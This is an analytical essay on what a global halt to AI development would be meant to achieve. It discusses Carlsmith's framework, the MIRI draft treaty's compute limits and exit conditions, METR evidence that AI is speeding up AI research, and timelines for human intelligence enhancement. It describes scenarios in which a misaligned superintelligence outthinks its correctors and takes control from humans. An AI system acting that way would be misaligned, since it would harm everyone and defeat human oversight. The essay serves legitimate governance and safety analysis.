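# What a global halt to AI development is supposed to buy time for

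## What a halt is and what an exit from it requires

A halt to AI development is an agreed and enforced stop to making artificial intelligence more capable in general. People would keep using existing systems, but nobody would train better ones. A slowdown is a weaker measure that lets development continue at a limited pace. Campaigners mostly propose moratoria, which are halts they mean to review or lift one day.

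The campaigners want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many of the leading AI companies openly aim to build it within a decade. The worry is that nobody yet knows how to align such a system, which means making it reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system that can outthink everyone who might correct it could permanently take control from humans, and some researchers expect that it would kill everyone.

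*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) sets out the basic case for restraint. (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself.) At each stage of development, the people building AI need enough time to make sure that the next systems will be safe before they build them. In a race, they do not get that time. A company that stops for a year to finish its safety work falls behind a competitor that did not stop, and the danger then comes from the competitor. A company with a lead can use it for safety work, but only for as many months as the lead is long. This is why a halt that binds everyone at once is appealing.

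Carlsmith uses a simple model with two countries to ask whether rivals would keep to a halt. If country A builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%; if country B does, A puts it at 60%; if both hold back, the eventual risk is 10%. When B is racing, A should race too, since 50% is better than 60% and A would rather run the resulting world than live under B. But when B holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and little that A could gain by winning would justify that. So mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The result depends on both governments believing the numbers. Carlsmith grants that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless.

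The 10% in this model is also based on the assumption that the countries use the halt to make the eventual system safer. If they only delay development, the risk will be the same when they resume as when they stopped.

### The 2025 Statement and the groups behind the demand

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that stays in place until two conditions hold. There must be "strong public buy-in", and scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of 22 October 2025, and the institute has since listed 134,015 signatories. The institute's polling found 64% agreement with the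 position and 5% support for the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

Both conditions must hold before development resumes, and both are vague. The Statement does not specify which scientists count, how broad their consensus must be, or who would declare either condition met. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good opinion poll, and the Statement does not specify in which countries. This vagueness matters less in a petition than it would in a treaty, and the institute's declared purpose was to make it common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush. But a government that adopted the two conditions as written would not know when to lift its ban.

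Four organizations are prominent among those now calling for a prohibition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied alignment for longer than almost anyone, has drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, lobbies for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its founder, Miotti, urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a manifesto also backed by trade unions and religious groups that includes a call for prohibition. The Future of Life Institute endorsed the declaration too, and has since added a nearer-term demand. Its policy director, Brakel, called in *We must pressure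 AI companies* (2026) for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

The declaration, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, differs from the Statement by one word. It requires a consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", while the Statement's wording is "will be done". This matters because scientists could agree that a safe method exists while doubting that the company about to build the system would use it. Their agreement would meet the declaration's first condition but not the Statement's.

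Many people want less than a halt. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video makers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute itself asked for a pause of at least six months in its 2023 open letter. A slowdown needs a limit on the pace of development and a fixed-length pause needs an end date, but an open-ended halt needs someone to write the conditions for ending it.

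### Red lights and green lights

Carlsmith separates three jobs that any scheme of restraint has to do. "Red-lighting" is stopping further progress in capabilities. "Safety progress" is research done in the meantime to make the next step less dangerous. "Green-lighting" is approving that step once it is safe enough. The more extreme proposals for a halt deal only with red-lighting, which Carlsmith thinks leaves out the harder part of the design.

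A complete halt is hard enough politically, but the rule is simple and the facilities that enforcers must watch are large. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous computing power, or "compute". The chips depend on a few firms, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and they run in big data centers that use a great deal of electricity. An inspector has to find out whether such a center is training a new model, but doesn't have to judge whether the model would be safe.

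Alignment research complicates the rule because much of it consists of experiments on real AI systems. If AI systems are to do most of the research, as Carlsmith hopes, the scheme must also allow them a lot of compute and give researchers access to models capable enough to be useful. Inspectors must then distinguish permitted work from forbidden work that may use the same machines. A country that shares its safety findings can also reveal how its laboratories build their models. Carlsmith considers this problem manageable, partly because countries need not share all of their safety research.

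Green-lighting is a more serious problem. Within one country, an AI regulator could approve systems without building them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. A company that wanted to take the next step would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to build or use. The regulator's staff would read the company's secrets, keep them from its competitors, and give or refuse permission.

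If one such regulator oversaw both the United States and China, its examiners might need to see how an American system works to judge its safety case. Some examiners would be Chinese, or might secretly work for China, so Washington would assume that whatever they saw would reach Beijing. Washington would also suspect Beijing of running a hidden AI program on computers that had escaped inspection. Leaked methods would strengthen such a program and shorten how long the halt could hold. Beijing would have the same reasons to distrust the process. Both governments could sincerely want a way to approve safe systems and still fail to agree on one because they lack a neutral examiner.

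Carlsmith sees a few uncomfortable ways around this. The countries could share everything, but then the one in front would give up its lead, which its security agencies would strongly oppose. They could have no approval procedure and stay halted. Or they could look for a middle option, such as more neutral examiners or AI tools that help verify a safety case without exposing its secrets. Carlsmith mentions these as possibilities and does not claim that anyone has made them work.

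Advocates of stopping first have a reasonable answer: the danger is urgent, a plain stop is easier to negotiate than an elaborate licensing scheme, and diplomats can work out the rest once things are calm. Carlsmith accepts that this might be right if further progress is dangerous enough. His reply is that a global stop may not stay effective for long, and the postponed questions would then become urgent quickly. He also suspects that governments are less likely to join a halt with no serious plan for ending it. The second point is a guess about politics and could go either way, since a simple ban has attractions of its own. The first seems to me-

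rit more weight, because it depends only on how long enforcement can work.

Carlsmith also pictures a series of gates rather than one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by free development. Restraint stays in force at every new level of capability, and developers move to the next level when they meet its standard. On this view, people will use the exit procedure many times, and the standards may have to change along the way, for instance if an unapproved project is catching up.

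### Five questions for every proposal

An exit plan describes what a halt is meant to produce and how development then resumes. It has to answer five questions. Four come from Carlsmith's three jobs, and the fifth comes from doubt about how long a halt can last.

1. What is the product?
2. How long does it take?
3. What test shows that it is ready?
4. Who decides?
5. What remains if the halt ends early?

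The obvious use of a halt is alignment research, though it matters a great deal whether people or AI systems do it. A halt could also give people time to develop humans with enhanced intelligence, who would take over the research, or working copies of human brains in software. Some people would use the time to prepare society for advanced AI, or to decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, and that imperfect enforcement rules this out anyway. The intended use determines what the halt must exempt. A plan that relies on AI systems to do the research has to keep capable models running, while one that relies on enhanced humans can do without them for years.

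What an exit requires also determines how long the halt must last. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so if the problem is hard they will need a very long time. Carlsmith expects enhancement of biological brains to take more than a decade, because scientists must first develop the methods, and the enhanced people must then come into being before they can start work. But he estimates that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer. These are one careful writer's guesses, though anyone proposing a plan that needs twenty years has to explain why they are wrong.

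Carlsmith objects to requiring proof, or near-unanimity among scientists, before a halt can end, because waiting also carries risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, counting threats to civilization, or about 1 point, counting individual deaths. A year of research that cuts the risk from 20% to 17% easily meets both thresholds, but a later year that cuts it from 1% to 0.95% meets neither, although some danger remains.

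In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and concludes that a delay of more than a few years is generally not worth it. Carlsmith gives future generations great weight and would accept a longer delay. Both approaches require an estimate of the remaining risk, which nobody knows how to measure to within a percentage point. Scientific consensus is a cruder test for ending a halt, but governments that distrust each other may find it easier to recognize.

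The power to approve superintelligence could go to national regulators, an international body or a single laboratory run jointly by several states. That role alone would give any of them considerable power. Carlsmith worries most about arrangements in which the same institution also builds and controls the system, and international schemes tend toward such arrangements because there is no neutral examiner.

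A halt may end before it achieves its purpose, because a government changes, a signatory withdraws or a hidden project catches up. Carlsmith illustrates the last case with an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. If the leading developers stop advancing while a rogue group with a tenth of their compute keeps improving its methods at that rate, the group needs about 3.3 halvings (log₂ 10) to catch up, which takes a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about 6.6 halvings, which takes about four and a half years. A halt would probably slow such research by depriving it of people and machines, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

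What the world has gained when a halt ends depends on the plan. Published alignment results and trained inspectors remain useful. If the plan was to raise a generation of more intelligent children, after four years those children would still be too young to contribute. The halt may also leave an "overhang", a stock of unused chips and methods that developers can exploit all at once when restraint fails, so that AI advances faster than it did before the halt.

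## The MIRI draft agreement and its conditions for lifting the halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The halt would last until somebody can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

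### What the draft forbids

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, let officials see the code and data, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the ceiling. People could keep using GPT-4 and its successors, but the draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

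Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ceiling on training compute low partly to leave a margin for better methods. The limits also have to match what inspectors can find. Under the draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must move into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore manage small training runs, but a banned one would be impractical.

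Better methods could still make AI more capable under a fixed ceiling, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban, and a ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

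The agreement's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training, and adjusts the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research. Either Council member can veto what it does. In an emergency, the Technical Body's director-general can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also amend the agreement's articles. Other signatories may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

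### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- The field of alignment research has a years-long record of solving alignment problems.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

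World leaders might add more, such as a remedy for mass unemployment or for the concentration of power.

This is more than the Statement on Superintelligence offers. An outsider can check a record of solved problems more easily than the state of scientific opinion. The fourth condition also implies that development would not simply return to competing companies.

But the list, introduced with "may include", comes from the discussion that precedes the draft and appears in none of the fifteen articles. The articles provide a procedure instead. The agreement has unlimited duration. The Technical Body could raise the ceiling on training in steps, as a technical change, if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. Building superintelligence would take an amendment, because Article I forbids it outright, and both governments would have to agree. Legally, the two governments could end the halt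 within a year or keep it for a century, regardless of what alignment researchers had achieved. Either could also block the end alone. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. That holds if the main danger is haste, but it also means that a government that expects to lose from a restart can refuse one indefinitely.

The authors' own account of the danger is a problem for the first condition. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, and nobody would build such systems during the halt. Researchers could compile an excellent record on the models they have and still not know whether their methods would work on much stronger ones. The second condition might close this gap, but only if experts can agree about how a method will perform on systems it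 has never been tried on. The draft does not name anyone to make that judgment.

The agreement also does not give anyone the job of producing the record. The Technical Body has seven divisions, including those for chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance. None is for alignment research or reviewing safety cases, though the director-general may create new divisions. The body's staff can test newly trained models, but the purpose is to find out whether the limits need revising. An appendix sketches six stages of international cooperation. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and on the social problems that superintelligence would cause, and in the sixth it applies the solutions. The sixth stage takes up one sentence, and the authors describe the whole sequence as hypothetical.

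MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, covers the articles on review, amendment and withdrawal but omits the conditions for lifting the halt. It ends with the hope that the agreement will buy "breathing room" for research, better coordination and more resilient infrastructure. MIRI would prefer to use that time to enhance human intelligence, but no article of the agreement provides for this.

The case for preparing to wait decades rests on uncertainty about how long a halt would need to last. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. Experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and even a correct solution could be hard to recognize with confidence. Leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still decide on a shorter one. They add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly,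 governments would want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher said that racing to stay ahead of China, by contrast, would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

These are good reasons to build a halt that *can* last for decades, but they do not show that it will need to. This affects what people should do in the meantime, because if alignment turns out to take ten years of work, the speed of that work matters a great deal.

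The halt could also end without meeting any of the conditions. A signatory may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, wording taken from arms control treaties. During those months it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it still faces sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if it pursues superintelligence. These terms might restrain a small country, but it is hard to picture the United States or China dismantling its own data centers on the way out, and if either left, not much of a coalition would remain to enforce the terms. The commentary mentions the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also had unlimited duration and which the United States left in 2019. When a reader questioned the withdrawal terms online, a co-author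 replied that they had little confidence in the specifics and expected the incentives of worried leaders to matter more.

Scher and colleagues also foresee a less orderly end to the halt, in which leaders weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves.

### The dispute over the exit plan

Barnett, Scher and colleagues (2025) announced the draft on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers debate. Commenters argued at length about whether the agreement has any exit plan.

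The critics mostly favored Plan A, a rival proposal that keeps AI development going under international control and uses AI systems for much of the safety research. One of them had taken part in wargames of agreements like MIRI's and reported that they often broke down. If a halt may not last thirty years, this critic argued, researchers should do as much alignment work as they can during it, using the most capable models they can safely control. The MIRI draft would slow that work, and the critic thought it fair to say that the draft lacks a good exit plan.

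How much the draft would slow alignment research depends on the kind of research. People could study any existing model and retrain it with up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. They could not study new, more capable models, which is the loss that matters most to the critics. Above 10²² FLOP, they could try only techniques on the approved list. Many alignment techniques are training techniques, so a researcher with a new way of making models honest would have to get it listed before testing it at that scale. The boundary of the research ban is still vague. When another reader asked for details, one of the authors replied that the team did not yet have good answers.

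The draft lets the Technical Body exempt particular activities, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, and lists safety evaluations as the first example. One defender described how this could work for research. If a team at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said it needed a large experiment to go further, the international body would ask a panel of independent researchers to check the claim. If they agreed, it would commission a data center. The defender thought governments would readily do this, but preferred to treat such cases as exceptions because gaining control over AI development comes first. Whether researchers need more time more than they need better models and more compute is a separate argument.

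The defenders mainly answered that nobody should expect more detail yet. The agreement creates a body that can change the rules and judge safety cases once researchers produce credible ones. One defender said that anything more specific would feel "pretty fake", since the people making the decision will know much more than anyone does today. A critic replied that a body that approves AI development case by case is more or less running Plan A. The defender also saw little difference, except in what each side would aim for in the near term once governments had the race under control.

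The defenders are right that nobody can yet list what a safety case for superintelligence must contain, and a treaty that included such a list would probably get it wrong. But much of an exit plan is administrative. Drafters could decide now who appoints the reviewers, who pays for the research, how large an advance a single approval covers, and what happens if the American reviewers accept a safety case and the Chinese reviewers reject it. Scher and colleagues were this specific about inspections. Their draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site and sets a limit of 20 visits a year.

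The disagreement between reviewers is the hardest of these to settle, because it brings back Carlsmith's problem, the lack of a neutral examiner. The draft requires the Technical Body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. That is tolerable for training runs under 10²⁴ FLOP, which would involve few secrets worth stealing. But under the same rule, a safety case for the first system beyond the old frontier would go to the developer's main rival. A joint project would avoid the problem if both countries took part, but the draft does not create one.

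The agreement has at least part of an exit plan. The authors name conditions for lifting the halt, and the articles provide a way to relax the limits and a body with the authority to do it. But hardly anything in the draft makes those conditions more likely to be met, and on that point the critics have the better argument. This would be fairly easy to fix by adding an article that sets up and funds an alignment program and reserves compute for it inside the monitored facilities. Such an article would be compatible with the rest of the text.

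### If AI already speeds up AI research

Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. They meant to stop AI development before anyone had built systems that could automate AI research. In August 2025 they judged that the models then in use did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer, so the draft can focus on training and let people keep using existing models.

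Two November 2026 findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put that premise in doubt. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

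The other finding concerns time horizons, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours, on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it had tested.

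Neither finding shows AI doing AI research alone. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and a research program also needs someone to choose what is worth trying. But AI could undermine the draft agreement without replacing researchers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at AI that can "substantially automate AI development". If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast mostly because of AI, the company is close to that threshold and may have passed it.

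Scher and colleagues write that after that point, governments would have to control inference, which means running trained models, as well as training. Otherwise the models could find more efficient algorithms, which could make up for the limits on hardware. They acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive than anything in their current framework.

In practice, training is much easier to recognize than misuse of a finished model. Training needs chips that exchange data very quickly, so inspectors can prevent it by allowing only slow connections between them. Slow connections would not stop people from running a model, and a model designing a better training algorithm may use the chips in much the same way as one writing accounting software. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might have to monitor what users ask for and what the models produce. Scher and colleagues warn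 that checking for permitted use could become more expensive as AI advances, or even impossible. They also concede that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have already released for download.

Governments could instead shut down the most capable models they can still reach. This would be easier to verify, since a switched-off chip does no research. But people would lose AI they already use, which the draft promises to preserve, and alignment researchers would lose the best models available to study. A coalition that adopted the agreement now would have to choose between shutting down these models and closely surveilling how people use AI, and would have to write the rules for either option itself.

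## Waiting for humans with enhanced intelligence

Losing the most capable AI models would matter little to MIRI's preferred plan, which is to keep the halt in place until some people are intelligent enough to solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for this plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

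### The case for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment has a solution, but that today's researchers are not good enough to know when they have found it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though knowing ought to feel different from merely believing that you know. Experiments usually correct scientists' mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers who can get a theory right from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalizations and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

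Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence enhancement, makes a related argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. He argues that extra brainpower should help people who need the first superintelligence to be safe more than it helps people who try to build powerful AI without caring about safety. The careful group gets only one attempt, so it can't rely on trial and error as the others can.

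Many AI researchers hope that AI systems will solve the alignment problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human scientists cannot solve would already be capable enough to be dangerous. Developers could not train it specifically to solve alignment, because they have no correct answers to train it on, and they could not check its proposals. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

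Ordinary people could not fully check a proposal from a human genius either, but they would have more reason to believe it was honest. This is a real advantage, but it concerns motives. The claim that enhanced people would also be *right* depends on the comparison with Einstein.

Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancing human intelligence the most promising of several paths that avoid AI, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also say it cannot work during an AI race, because even greatly enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem.

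In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a target of many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations (SDs) above the mean. One SD is 15 IQ points. About one person in a billion is six SDs above the mean and one in a trillion is seven, so probably nobody alive is at that level. IQ tests can't show what such a person could do, and the target is a guess about how hard an unsolved problem is.

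### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method already on sale. A fertility clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose which one to implant. The score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The company Herasight sells an IQ predictor, and choosing an embryo with it adds 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

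The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is roughly

gain = *E*ₙ × *r* × 15/√2,

where *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. *E*ₙ is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SDs: 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The √2 is there because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, assumes that the best possible score of this kind would explain 14% of the variance in IQ. That makes *r* about 0.37 (the square root of 0.14), so predicted IQ varies among siblings with an SD of about 4 points (0.37 × 15/√2). The best of ten embryos would then be about 6 points (1.54 × 4) above the average embryo. According to *Superbabies*, a typical cycle of fertility treatment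 yields about five embryos, which lowers the gain to 4.6 points. A hundred embryos would raise it only to 10. For comparison, when people take an IQ test twice, thirty days apart, their scores differ by 8 points on average.

The scores have improved a great deal. In 2016 Gwern, a writer who modeled the whole procedure, including embryos that fail to implant, estimated a gain of less than one point. The developers of a newer commercial score report a correlation of about 0.45 with general ability within families, which would give about 7 points from ten embryos. That correlation includes a correction for the unreliability of short tests, and without it the correlation is 0.36, close to the blog's assumed limit. The developers keep their algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot check the score's accuracy.

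Better scores will not solve the main problem, which is that the gain flattens as the number of embryos grows. There is also some risk of side effects. The Infinitesimal describes a result for which nobody has a good explanation: variants that go with higher IQ in children who carry them tend to go with *lower* IQ in children whose parents carry them but did not pass them on.

### Repeated selection and germline editing

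Repeated selection would keep the gains from flattening. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed a version in 2013. A laboratory would start with stem cells and put them through meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm and shuffles the parents' genes. It would read the DNA of the resulting cells, combine the best ones, grow new stem cells from them and start again, and only a cell from the last round would become a child. The gains would accumulate because each round creates new combinations to choose from.

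Benson-Tilsen calculates that, if meiosis in culture worked, this could raise the polygenic score by 10 SDs in a few months for very roughly $100,000. With a score that explains about 12% of the variance in IQ, each SD of selection raises IQ by about a third of an SD, so the child would gain about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. That is less than half of the seven-SD target, though exceptionally intelligent parents could supply some of the rest.

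Meiosis in culture does not yet work with human cells. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) reviews the progress so far. In 2016, one team turned mouse stem cells into eggs with the help of ovary cells from mouse embryos, and the eggs produced fertile offspring. Other teams have since turned human stem cells into cells that resemble the precursors of eggs, and in 2024 one team got some human cells partway through meiosis. Nobody has turned a human stem cell into a mature egg.

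In the missing stage, a growing egg acquires its imprints, chemical marks on the DNA that control which genes are active. A cell with the wrong marks cannot grow into a healthy baby, even if its genes are excellent. Benson-Tilsen considers getting these marks right the main bottleneck for strong germline methods, which make large changes to the DNA a child inherits, and a bigger problem than knowing which genes to choose.

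A laboratory might avoid much of the bottleneck by assembling whole chromosomes taken from natural sperm or eggs, which already have the right epigenetic marks. Petris and colleagues moved a human chromosome into a special cell, altered the chromosome, and used it to replace the matching one in other human cells with little damage (*High-fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination*, 2025). They did this to help build synthetic genomes, but choosing chromosomes for a child would need similar techniques.

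The other strong method is germline editing, which changes individual letters of the DNA. Denecke and Korpan, who founded a company to develop this method, estimate in *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) that 500 well-chosen edits would add about 50 IQ points. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos in 2018 by injecting the editing molecules directly, but Denecke and Korpan think his technique allows perhaps five edits before the embryo has grown too much. To make hundreds of edits, a laboratory would have to work on stem cells in a dish. It would make a few changes, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat.

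An edited cell would then have to become an embryo. Denecke and Korpan have the most hope for super-SOX, an engineered protein that returns cells to a very early embryonic state. Mice grown from cells treated with it survived to adulthood much more often than mice made with the standard method. The treated cells cannot form a placenta, so a donor embryo would have to supply one. In early 2025 the inventor was looking for $4 million to test the method in monkeys. At that time, the record for cumulative edits in stem cells was about 10. Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

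All these estimates assume that the effects of many variants add up, even far outside the normal range. Denecke and Korpan point out that breeders have increased the weight of chickens by about 40 SDs, mostly by combining variants that already existed. But breeders had many generations to discover what else they were changing, and modern chickens are not especially healthy.

### Methods for people already alive

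Adult gene editing would make the same kind of edits in the brain cells of living people. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* gives 2 or 3 SDs as an optimistic upper limit on the gain. The editors are hard to deliver to enough brain cells, and they can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also act in childhood, so editing them in an adult would be too late.

The best-known proposal was an article that Denecke and Korpan published in 2023. In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one of the two wrote that the article had been far too optimistic and that the idea could not work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. That author still thought the goal was worth a large project and planned to spend a year mapping out possible methods. But the author considered germline engineering a lot easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Another participant thought a germline gain of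 2 standard deviations was very likely in the first generation, and a gain of 3 to 6 or more was pretty likely. This participant mainly doubted whether the genetic effects would continue without diminishing returns.

Another participant in the exchange imagined brain-computer interfaces that added 3 or 4 standard deviations of intelligence. The replies were skeptical, and there is no good estimate of the gain. Surgeons can already implant electrodes that read signals from neurons, but nobody knows how to write software that would help a brain think. Benson-Tilsen finds it more promising to link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and let the neurons adapt to the connection. In 2024, implants had fewer than 10,000 connections, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. A major effect would probably need more than a million connections.

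Brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software. Scientists would have to learn how neurons work, scan a brain in great detail and run a simulation of it. The simulated person could think faster, make copies of themselves and try out improvements, so IQ points would not be a useful measure of the gain. Scientists partly understand what a neuron does within a second, but they know much less about the slower changes that thinking also depends on. Traders on one prediction market have put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48%, though they have little reason to estimate such distant odds carefully.

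Brain emulation fits badly with a halt. Benson-Tilsen warns that a partly working emulation could be a major advance in AI, and that its values might drift from those of the original person. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have good reason to forbid emulation. The main argument for trusting enhanced humans, that they still have ordinary human brains, would also not apply to emulations.

### Adding up the years

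Germline methods are the strongest option with a fairly clear path, but they are slow because the children have to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* (2026), a post promoting enhancement, pointed out that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Estimates of when the technique will be ready vary more. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one defender of germline methods thought $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly produce a strong technique within 5 or 10 years. The estimate in the LessWrong exchange is up to 20 years.

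| Route | Years to a usable technique | Years to a birth | Years to a trained researcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 0 | 1 | 20–25 | 21–26 |
| Strong germline method, well funded | 5–10 | 1 | 20–25 | 26–36 |
| Strong germline method, slower progress | 20 | 1 | 20–25 | 41–46 |

If a well-funded program began in 2027, its first researchers would start work between 2053 and 2063. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last 36 to 46 years, and it is doubtful that it could last even 30.

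The defender's estimate of 5 to 10 years covers only the technology, not regulatory delays or parents' reluctance. A skeptic in the same comments expected a cautious society to let one lightly modified generation grow up before allowing larger changes, and made what they called a wild guess of 50 years in total. The reasoning seems sound, since a government careful enough to halt AI for fear of an untested technology might well want to see lightly edited children become healthy adults before it approved hundreds of edits per child.

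Adult methods would skip the childhood and most of the training, so an adult technique could produce enhanced researchers sooner than the well-funded germline program even if scientists needed another 25 years to invent it. This is a strong reason to fund research on adult methods despite their poor prospects. Researchers could also improve an adult method within months of seeing its results, but they would wait years to learn whether a germline method had worked. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *SFF's HSEE grant round* that germline methods are harder to improve by repeated trials, but favors them because they seem likely to work and because preventing disease justifies the research anyway.

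AI could shorten the wait for a technique to enhance human intelligence, though not the time that enhanced children would need to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built narrowly for biotechnology might help, and some such tools would remain available under a halt that leaves existing systems in use.

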